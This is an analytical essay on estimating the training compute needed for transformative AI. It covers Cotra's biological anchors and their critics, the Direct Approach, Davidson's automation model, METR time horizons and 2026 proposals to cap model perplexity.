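Every anchor except evolution rests on an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate it. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The second takes the computation needed to imitate a part that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and the fourth starts from how much information its neurons can exchange.

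The first method is to count the brain's signals. A brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on about 0.1 to 1 signals a second, or $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second in total. If it takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of one signal, the brain does the equivalent of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP a second is enough.

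Others put the figure lower. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* narrows the count to at most $10^{14}$ signals a second and treats $10^{14}$ FLOP a second, about the speed of a gaming graphics card, as a very conservative upper limit. One reply accepts the count but argues that a graphics card's nominal speed overstates how much of a brain it could imitate, because only a few synapses are active at any moment and the card handles such scattered operations badly.

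Cotra centred her estimate on $10^{15}$ and multiplied it by ten, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains.

### The neural-network anchors

For three of the anchors, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would be a much larger version of the networks of 2020. The compute needed to train it is then

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the compute the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples that a model of this size needs. In a worked example, Cotra sets $K$ at 1,700 and $\alpha$ at 0.8.

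$H$ is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be years for a model learning to run a company.

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, works as follows.

1. The model runs at $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second.
2. The networks of 2020 used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input. Keeping up with human speech, reading and reactions would take 0.1 to 10 such passes a second, so each parameter accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP a second. Cotra settled on about 30, which gives $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters.
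3. A model of this size needs $1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$, training examples. That is roughly two per parameter.
4. The horizon lies between 17 minutes and 12 days. Cotra used a log-uniform distribution, which gives each order of magnitude in the range the same probability, so the median is $3.2 \times 10^{4}$ seconds, or nearly nine hours.

Multiplying these gives

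$$10^{16} \times (3.2 \times 10^{4}) \times (6.5 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2 \times 10^{35}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra drew each quantity from a distribution, and her median was $3 \times 10^{34}$, about seven times lower than the product of the central values. With the central values, the model would train on about 660 billion years of experience at human speed. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft at a professional level, trained on 400,000 years.

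The other two anchors differ only in the horizon. The median is $10^{31}$ FLOP for a short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) and $10^{38}$ FLOP for a long one (12 days to 32 years).

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly networks learn. GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. A transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and decades of work on training algorithms had not achieved that. The model might therefore have to acquire this ability during training, a process researchers call meta-learning. Evolution selected animals for fast learning over generations that lasted months or years, and it might take as long to tell which of two models learns better.

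But there are several ways to shorten the horizon. Human graders can reward steps that usually lead to good results, without waiting for the results. Long chains of reasoning may divide into short steps, and skills learned on tasks that take minutes may carry over to tasks that take days. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to beat strong players using a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

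Most training would mix horizons, and the average is extremely sensitive to the mixture. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the examples have a horizon of one second, the same fraction of the remainder have ten seconds, and so on in tenfold steps up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if $q$ is 0.8 and 4.4 years if $q$ is 0.2.

*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes reinforcement learning experiments in which only part of the data requirement grew with the horizon. If the same is true of much larger models, multiplying the whole requirement by $H$ overstates the effect of long horizons.

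### Genome, lifetime and evolution

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, because evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible ways of wiring a brain. The human genome holds only about $7.5 \times 10^{8}$ bytes. Cotra used this number for $P$, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years, and her median estimate was $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP.

She doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to control about ten million FLOP a second instead of the usual handful. She also thought that researchers would already have noticed if so few parameters were enough. By her estimate, a network about a tenth the size of a mouse brain might learn new video games as fast as people do. Under the neural-network formula, training it would take $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. With the genome's parameter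 count, training would have cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had trained one.

The lifetime anchor uses a brain's total computation and needs no parameter count. At $10^{15}$ FLOP a second, a brain does $10^{24}$ FLOP in a billion seconds, or 32 years. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* notes that, by Cotra's figures, this much compute cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra raised the estimate a thousandfold because machines had needed far more experience than people. GPT-3's training text corresponds to about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for 10,000 lifetimes. Manufactured objects also tend to cost $10^{3}$ to $10^{5}$ times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

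She then ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ FLOP and lowered the probability of those between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$, reasoning that some company would already have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough. This adjustment removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, which appeared about 600 million years ago. She assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about $10^{4}$ FLOP a second, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time:

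$$10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{16}\ \text{s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

By the same method, the brains of all living humans do about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a second, slightly less than the worms.

Secondary accounts sometimes give a much higher figure. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, puts this anchor at $10^{45}$. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists $10^{41}$ as Cotra's figure and $10^{45}$ as a separate estimate by Erdil, based on thermodynamics.

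| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, skewed upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | $10^{31}$ | Horizon from 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | Parameters uncertain by 3 orders of magnitude either way | 10% |
| Medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | Horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
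| Long horizon | $10^{38}$ | Horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, skewed downwards | 10% |
| None of these | Higher still | | 10% |

The last row covers the possibility that every anchor is too low, for instance because no available training method could find a transformative model, however large the run. Cotra thought a weight of 25 percent would also be defensible for this row, but she didn't see how anyone could justify 50 percent.

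### How wide the estimate is

The six medians span 13 orders of magnitude. If we treat each anchor as a single number at its median, the weighted average of the exponents is 34.6 and their standard deviation is 3.5. So the choice of anchor makes the requirement uncertain by a factor of about 3,000 in either direction, before we count the spread within each anchor.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered values from one second to several years plausible, and the formula multiplies by the horizon. The three neural-network anchors receive 65 of the 90 percentage points assigned to anchors, and differences in the horizon alone spread their medians across seven orders of magnitude.

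The size of the model may matter nearly as much. A higher estimate of the brain's compute implies a model that uses more compute per second and has more parameters, which in turn need more data. If Carlsmith's figure for the brain is ten times too low, the training requirement based on it is about 60 times too low. Cotra allowed for the model size to be off by about three orders of magnitude in either direction.

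The exponent $\alpha$ contributes less. In the discussion of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, the suggested range was 0.3 to 1.6. If we extrapolate from a model of GPT-3's size to one with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, that range changes the data requirement by a factor of about 16,000.

In 2022, research on compute-optimal training showed that models should train on more text per parameter. This finding reduced the compute needed to train a good model, but it raises the requirement estimated by Cotra's formula, because the formula uses a fixed parameter count taken from the brain.

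### Objections to the method

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that brains and machines use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. In an extreme case, a person who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers uses about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, by Carlsmith's figure, while a chip needs a few operations. The anchors are informative only if the ratio of brain to machine compute is much closer to one for the work that a transformative model would do, and Cotra had no direct evidence of that.

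Cotra had an indirect check on her estimates, which implied that the AI models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. Karnofsky cites a comparison by Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, who found that AI systems could probably match the most impressive things honeybees do. Cotra argued that if the true requirement were ten orders of magnitude lower than she estimated, models should already have rivalled primates, and if it were ten orders higher, they should have fallen far short of fruit flies. This is some evidence against errors that large, but it is hard to say what would make a language model as capable as a bee. Even if the comparison is sound, her estimates could still be off by several orders of magnitude.

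The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the model mostly restates Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing. If the price keeps falling for long enough, developers will be able to afford any fixed requirement, even the computation of all evolution. Alexander replied that continued hardware progress is an assumption like any other, and that getting from it to a date still takes a calculation. The size of the requirement therefore still matters. But nostalgebraist was right that a few inputs largely determine the result. He also pointed out that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image recognition.

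In his reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful. An anchor can provide a bound even if it is far from the truth, as long as we know in which direction it errs. Karnofsky considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning makes progress much faster than natural selection. AlphaStar's entire training run used less compute than Cotra's estimate for one second of evolution, a process that began when the only animals with neurons resembled tiny jellyfish.

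This supports the top of the range better than the bottom. Machines can do arithmetic with far less computation than a brain uses, so the lifetime anchor isn't a lower bound. The upper bound is also incomplete, because the $10^{41}$ FLOP covers only nervous systems. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate an environment for the animals to live in, which could take a very large amount of computation.

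### Faster growth than Cotra expected

By early 2026 there were five years of data to compare with the forecast. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to grade Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year, a difference that compounds to about 230-fold over five years.

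Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year (by coincidence the same number as the expected total), compared with about 2.8 implied by the forecasts.

Other forecasters also underestimated physical compute. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with an upper limit of $1.4 \times 10^{26}$. Grok 4 used more than three times that upper limit.

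Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought researchers could improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a broad ability. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is fastest on the hard ones, where there is the most room to improve.

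She also capped the total gain from better algorithms, at a factor of 1,000 by 2100 for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3.0 each year, they would reach that cap in a little over six years.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had noticed the problem earlier. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he reran the model with his own inputs and got a median of 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence. He also argued that Cotra made the model overconfident by using single values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress. Events support him, because a wide distribution for algorithmic progress would have given early dates much more weight. But a model that yields 2030 or 2050 depending on its inputs mostly reflects the forecaster's judgement of those inputs.

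### The dispute over the retrospective

Alexander thinks Cotra's method did fairly well, because correcting one or two growth rates brings its forecast close to those many experts gave in early 2026. He also replies to Yudkowsky that no new paradigm has made compute trends irrelevant, as Yudkowsky had expected, but grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect transformative AI before the 2050s.

Critics of the retrospective reply that reasoning models were such a shift. They estimate that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came instead from having models reason for longer before answering, which Cotra's formula leaves out.

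Cotra's defenders reply that inference soon costs more than hiring people, so it can make a large difference only in narrow fields. Binder's data weaken that reply, at least for mathematics. An average solution cost $110, and he assumed that a mathematician would have needed more than four months to find it. Even if the failed attempts raised the cost a hundredfold, it would still be less than four months of a mathematician's salary.

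Alexander defends the strange anchors by noting that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. The weighted average, $10^{34.6}$, is indeed almost the same as that anchor's median. The critics also object to this defence, because two implausible estimates that cancel out are not evidence for the one in the middle.

The partial cancellation of errors doesn't make up for ignorance here as it does in an ordinary rough calculation, because Cotra's horizon could be anything from a second to decades. In an ordinary calculation, every factor is approximately known. If each of five factors is off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of less than five.

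### Why the threshold is still untested

If $T$ is the compute requirement, $C_0$ the effective compute available at the start and $g$ its yearly growth factor, then the compute becomes available after

$$t = \frac{\log(T / C_0)}{\log g}$$

years. Crox's report card measures $g$. It contains no information about $T$, and the same growth data would fit just as well if the true requirement were a thousand times higher. The corrected model's date of around 2030 agrees with what many forecasters believed in early 2026, but those forecasters were looking at the same compute trends, and their agreement is not an observation of transformative AI.

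Large training runs that fail to produce transformative AI are evidence about $T$. To compare them with the anchors, we must convert their compute into its 2020 equivalent, which depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for that rate, given in the first section, runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50 per year. Grok 4, for example, appeared five years after Cotra's report and used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

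| Algorithmic progress per year | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent FLOP | Anchors with a lower median |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ | Lifetime |
| 3× | $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ | Lifetime |
| 10× | $5 \times 10^{31}$ | Lifetime, short horizon |
| 50× | $1.6 \times 10^{35}$ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

No model has yet sped up world growth tenfold, so the lifetime median looks too low at any of these rates, and four of the six medians look too low at the highest rate. But passing a median would not refute an anchor, because each distribution extends far above its median. The short-horizon anchor also applies to a model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, so training a smaller model for longer does not test it.

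Alexander also concludes that the anchor based on seconds is wrong, noting that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training signal, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do. If anything, a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and can now work for hours is evidence that short-horizon training can produce the ability to do long tasks.

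Research mathematics offers a partial check on another input, the compute a model needs while it works. Cotra estimated this at $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second. Binder's estimate for AI solutions to open problems is about $10^{13}$ FLOP per second of the human work they replace. The two measures differ because a model may need fewer steps than a person to reach the same result. Mathematics is also only a small part of the work transformative AI would have to do. If $10^{13}$ were still the right value for $F$, the medium-horizon calculation would give about $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP instead of $2 \times 10^{35}$.

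## Estimating the requirement from prediction error, automation and task length

Cotra's anchors are biological quantities, so evidence from new AI models can correct them only indirectly. Later forecasters started from properties of the models themselves that researchers can measure, or at least define: how well a model predicts text, what share of human work it can do, and how long a task it can finish. Each approach replaces uncertainty about the brain with uncertainty about a different quantity, and the estimates differ mainly in how strongly the compute requirement depends on that quantity.

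### Text that passes for human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out a method now known as the Direct Approach. They estimate how much training compute a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's over a given length, such as that of a scientific paper.

If the floor in the scaling law reflects only the unpredictability of human text, the loss above it is a divergence $D$, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones:

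$$D(C) = L(C) - L_\infty = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The divergence $D$ also determines how quickly a judge can tell the two sources apart. An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text one token at a time. Each token shifts the log odds towards "human" or "model", and when the text is human the shift averages $D$ per token towards "human". A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence in either answer needs odds of nine to one, or 2.2 on the natural log scale. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net shift is $0.9 \times 2.2 - 0.1 \times 2.2$, or about 1.76, which takes $1.76/D$ tokens on average.

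Real experts notice less than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor $s$. The length $k$ at which an expert can tell, and the compute needed to reach a given $k$, are then

$$k = \frac{1.76\,s}{D(C)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = \left(\frac{A\,k}{1.76\,s}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The paper illustrates $k$ with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program should play at about grandmaster level, because nearly all games end in fewer moves.

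For a scientific paper, Epoch AI estimates the average length at about 5,600 tokens and the median slowdown at 53, so the divergence must fall to about 0.017. On the refitted Chinchilla curve from the first section, the divergence is 0.14 at $10^{24}$ FLOP and reaches 0.017 at about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. The original 2022 constants, which Barnett and Besiroglu used, give about $10^{31}$ FLOP.

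### Why the result is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model indistinguishable from an expert is at least as competent as one. A model can also be competent without resembling an expert, as when a program plays Go superbly in a style that no one would mistake for a person's. A model trained to imitate scientists has to reproduce their habits of phrasing, which adds nothing to the science. Another method may therefore reach the same competence with less compute, so the calculation gives an upper bound on the compute required.

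Research mathematics supports this reading. With Grok 4's training compute and the methods of 2022, the formula gives a $k$ of only about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words. Later models solved open problems with much longer arguments. The comparison is loose because those models had better training methods and possibly more compute, but they also didn't have to write like mathematicians to solve these problems.

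The ceiling is "soft" because it holds only if the inputs are right, and Barnett and Besiroglu name $k$ as the largest source of uncertainty. Nobody knows whether automating science requires a convincing paper, a convincing book or something much shorter. With $\alpha$ at 0.18, making the text ten times longer takes about 400,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for $k$ is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone spreads the compute requirement over more than 11 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI polled its own staff to estimate the slowdown, and the answers ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th.

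If the two inputs are independent, the 80 percent range for the requirement covers about 15 orders of magnitude. The median is about $3 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP with the refitted constants and $6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP with the original ones. To turn the ceiling into a central estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above $10^{25}$ FLOP by five-sevenths. This factor, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, would lower the median with the original constants to about $10^{32}$ FLOP.

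I think the floor is a more serious problem than these ranges suggest.

The original Chinchilla fit put the loss floor at 1.69, and the refit put it at 1.82. The gap is about eight times the divergence that a paper-length text allows, so the method depends on a quantity much smaller than the error in the floor it is measured from. The fitted floor may also include error that this kind of model can never remove. If that error were only 0.01, an expert with the median slowdown would detect the model after about 9,300 tokens, regardless of training compute.

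Loss also measures how well a model predicts human text, while the judge reads text the model wrote. A rare blunder that no scientist would make can immediately show the judge that the writer is a model, yet hardly affect the model's loss.

Barnett and Besiroglu suggest two ways to test parts of this approach. The first would measure the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for identifying its source quickly and with well-calibrated confidence. The second would apply the formula to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute needed for mastery is already known.

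### Loss as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as loss per token, so the proposal relies on the relation between loss and ability.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures he released. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce the breakthroughs in mathematics. (These numbers are not comparable with the Chinchilla losses, because the text and the tokens differ.) Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on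 perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over a FLOP count because better pre-training methods lower it even when compute stays the same. But a target loss is hard to convert into compute because the result depends heavily on the assumed loss floor. With an exponent of 0.18, as in the Chinchilla refit, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 6 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 290 times as much if the floor is 0.65.

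Researchers also cannot tell in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Mowshowitz also notes that results on the scale changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from reasoning and other training after the main run.

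Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool, but his main objection was that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from the exchange in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

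Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training to make the measured loss worse while the model stays as capable, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token, so a fair comparison needs an adjustment. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment would not be hard.

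In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted capability scores for 19 open-weight reasoning models to the underlying model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3-point yearly rise in the best open model's score. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. If so, models with the same loss can do more each year, which makes any threshold stated as a loss easier to meet and is another reason to treat the Direct Approach as an upper bound.

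### A range instead of a line

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the compute needed for partial and for full automation, instead of a single threshold above which AI is suddenly transformative. Its central estimate is that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take $10^{32}$ FLOP to train AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and $10^{36}$ FLOP to train AI that can perform all of them. A task counts only if organisations could profitably automate it within a year of making that a priority.

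Between the two points lie four orders of magnitude, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible. He bases this on several weak pieces of evidence:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude.
- A brain 10 percent larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. By what he calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger may need 100 times the training compute, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
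- If short-horizon training is enough for a fifth of tasks but the rest need the long horizons in Cotra's report, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.
- Companies may find it so awkward to automate part of a job that AI capable of doing so is nearly capable of doing the whole job. That would make the gap smaller.

A narrower gap makes the change more abrupt. Suppose the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly with each tenfold increase in effective compute, from 20 percent at $10^{32}$ FLOP to 100 percent at $10^{36}$, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the share rises by 20 percentage points a year. It would rise by all 80 points in a single year if the gap were one order of magnitude, and by 10 points a year if the gap were eight.

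In Davidson's model the slope also steepens as AI takes over part of the research that improves AI. If AI automates a share $x$ of tasks, people can concentrate on the others, and output rises by a factor between

$$\frac{1}{1-x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

Automating half of all tasks raises output two- to eightfold, and automating three-quarters raises it 4- to 64-fold. The lower figure in each range assumes that AI only matches human output on each automated task. The upper figure assumes unlimited AI labour on those tasks, and that the remaining human work limits output to the degree Davidson thinks most likely.

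Without this feedback, Davidson calculates that effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap would take eight years. With the feedback and his best guesses for all inputs, it would take about five. The median of 10,000 simulations with varying inputs is about three years, with an 80 percent range from 0.8 to 12.5.

If the requirement for full automation stays at $10^{36}$ FLOP, a wider gap means that AI can automate 20 percent of tasks with less compute. AI can then start speeding up research sooner, so the transition takes longer but full automation arrives earlier.

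In Epoch AI's GATE model, too, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute, reaching 100% at the model's central requirement of $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. This is close to Davidson's $10^{36}$, but both models draw on Cotra's anchors, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Davidson's simulations raise Cotra's distribution by one order of magnitude because automating every cognitive task is a harder goal than the one she considered.

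The weakest assumption in both models is that tasks lie along a single scale of compute. In the protein models, more compute kept improving structure prediction, but predictions of mutation effects stalled for lack of the right data. If some economically important tasks are like predicting mutation effects, those tasks have no compute threshold. Davidson acknowledges that he does not model data and that the share of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how far current models have progressed toward full automation.

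### How long a task AI can finish

A time horizon is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, which we can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 0.9, the 80 percent time horizon is about a fifth of $h$.

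METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. According to Epoch AI, this trend accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval spans four doublings because the model could already do most of the tasks in the set. Measuring the stronger models released since then requires longer tasks, which are expensive to time because people have to do them first.

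*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is based partly on this trend. The group estimated the horizon at which AI could take over the work of programmers at a leading AI company, then extrapolated the trend to predict when models would reach it. This approach requires estimating a sufficient task length instead of an amount of compute, and opinions on that length differ widely. A programmer who can finish a month-long project may need few new skills to finish a year-long one, or the longer project may require judgement that month-long tasks never test.

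The forecast also depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. If long projects need few extra skills, each doubling should come faster than the one before. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, an unlimited number of doublings fits into the time that ten would take at the initial pace, so the required task length hardly affects the forecast.

Compute comes back in because the passage of time does not itself lengthen horizons. Researchers buy more chips and find better methods, and the calendar trend holds only while they keep doing so at the same rate. The AI Futures model published at the end of 2025 therefore ties the horizon to effective compute. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months while effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, then

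$$h \propto C^{m}, \qquad m = \frac{12}{d}\cdot\frac{\log 2}{\log g}$$

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, $m$ is about 0.5 for a doubling time of seven months and 0.7 for five months. If that growth slowed to about threefold a year, a five-month doubling time would become roughly ten months. The table applies the formula to a model that starts at 14.5 hours, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

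| Sufficient task length | Doublings needed | Extra effective compute, 7-month doubling | Extra effective compute, 5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.5 | 2.1 orders of magnitude | 1.5 orders of magnitude |
| One year | 7.1 | 4.1 orders of magnitude | 3.0 orders of magnitude |
| Ten years | 10.4 | 6.1 orders of magnitude | 4.3 orders of magnitude |

The weakest assumption is that a horizon measured on software applies to other work. Binder assumed that each open problem solved by AI in 2026 would have taken a mathematician about 740 hours, some 50 times METR's February figure. The models failed on most of the problems they tried, so 740 hours is not a 50 percent horizon, and the October model was newer than the one METR measured. Even so, the difference suggests that horizons vary greatly between fields. They may be far shorter where a computer cannot check the work.

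### Comparing the spreads

| Method | Main unknown | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Length of text that must pass for human | $3 \times 10^{32}$ or $6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, depending on the fit | About 15 orders of magnitude (80 percent range) |
| Davidson's model | Compute for 20 percent and for all tasks | $10^{32}$ and $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Gap of 1 to 8 orders of magnitude, plus the spread of Cotra's anchors |
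| Time horizons | Task length that would suffice | 3 to 4 orders of magnitude beyond an early 2026 model, for year-long tasks | 1.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, for lengths from a month to ten years |

The Direct Approach and the time-horizon method both depend on an unknown length, but the compute requirement rises much faster with length in the Direct Approach. There, ten times more compute makes the convincing text only 1.5 times longer, so a tenfold error in the required length changes the compute estimate by 5.6 orders of magnitude. Measured time horizons have grown three to five times longer for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the same error changes that method's estimate by only 1.4 to 1.9 orders of magnitude.

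The narrower range also reflects an easier target, since automating the programming at an AI company is a smaller achievement than transforming the world economy. The table leaves out any further compute, data or experiments that the larger transformation would take. Davidson's range accounts for these further requirements, but he had to guess how wide to make it.

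## From an uncertain threshold to a date

Forecasters do not know exactly how much compute transformative AI requires or how fast compute will grow, so they work with probabilities. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the threshold is $x$ FLOP or lower, and let $C(t)$ be the effective compute of the largest training run in year $t$. The probability that developers have crossed the threshold by year $t$ is then

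$$P(t) = F(C(t))$$

Cotra's model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach model both have this form. $P(t)$ is the probability that enough compute exists, which makes it an upper limit on the probability that the capability has arrived. The capability will arrive later if developers still lack the right data or nobody has made the attempt.

### An illustrative example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the threshold has a log-uniform distribution from $10^{27}$ to $10^{41}$ FLOP and that effective compute starts at the bottom of that range. Each of the fourteen orders of magnitude has a probability of one in fourteen. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, then

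$$P(t) = \frac{t\,\log_{10} g}{14}$$

If compute grows 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude) a year, the rate on the report card for Cotra's forecast, the chance of having crossed the threshold rises by about 7.4 percentage points a year and reaches 50 percent after 6.8 years. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Cotra expected, the chance rises by about 4 points a year and reaches 50 percent after 12.6 years.

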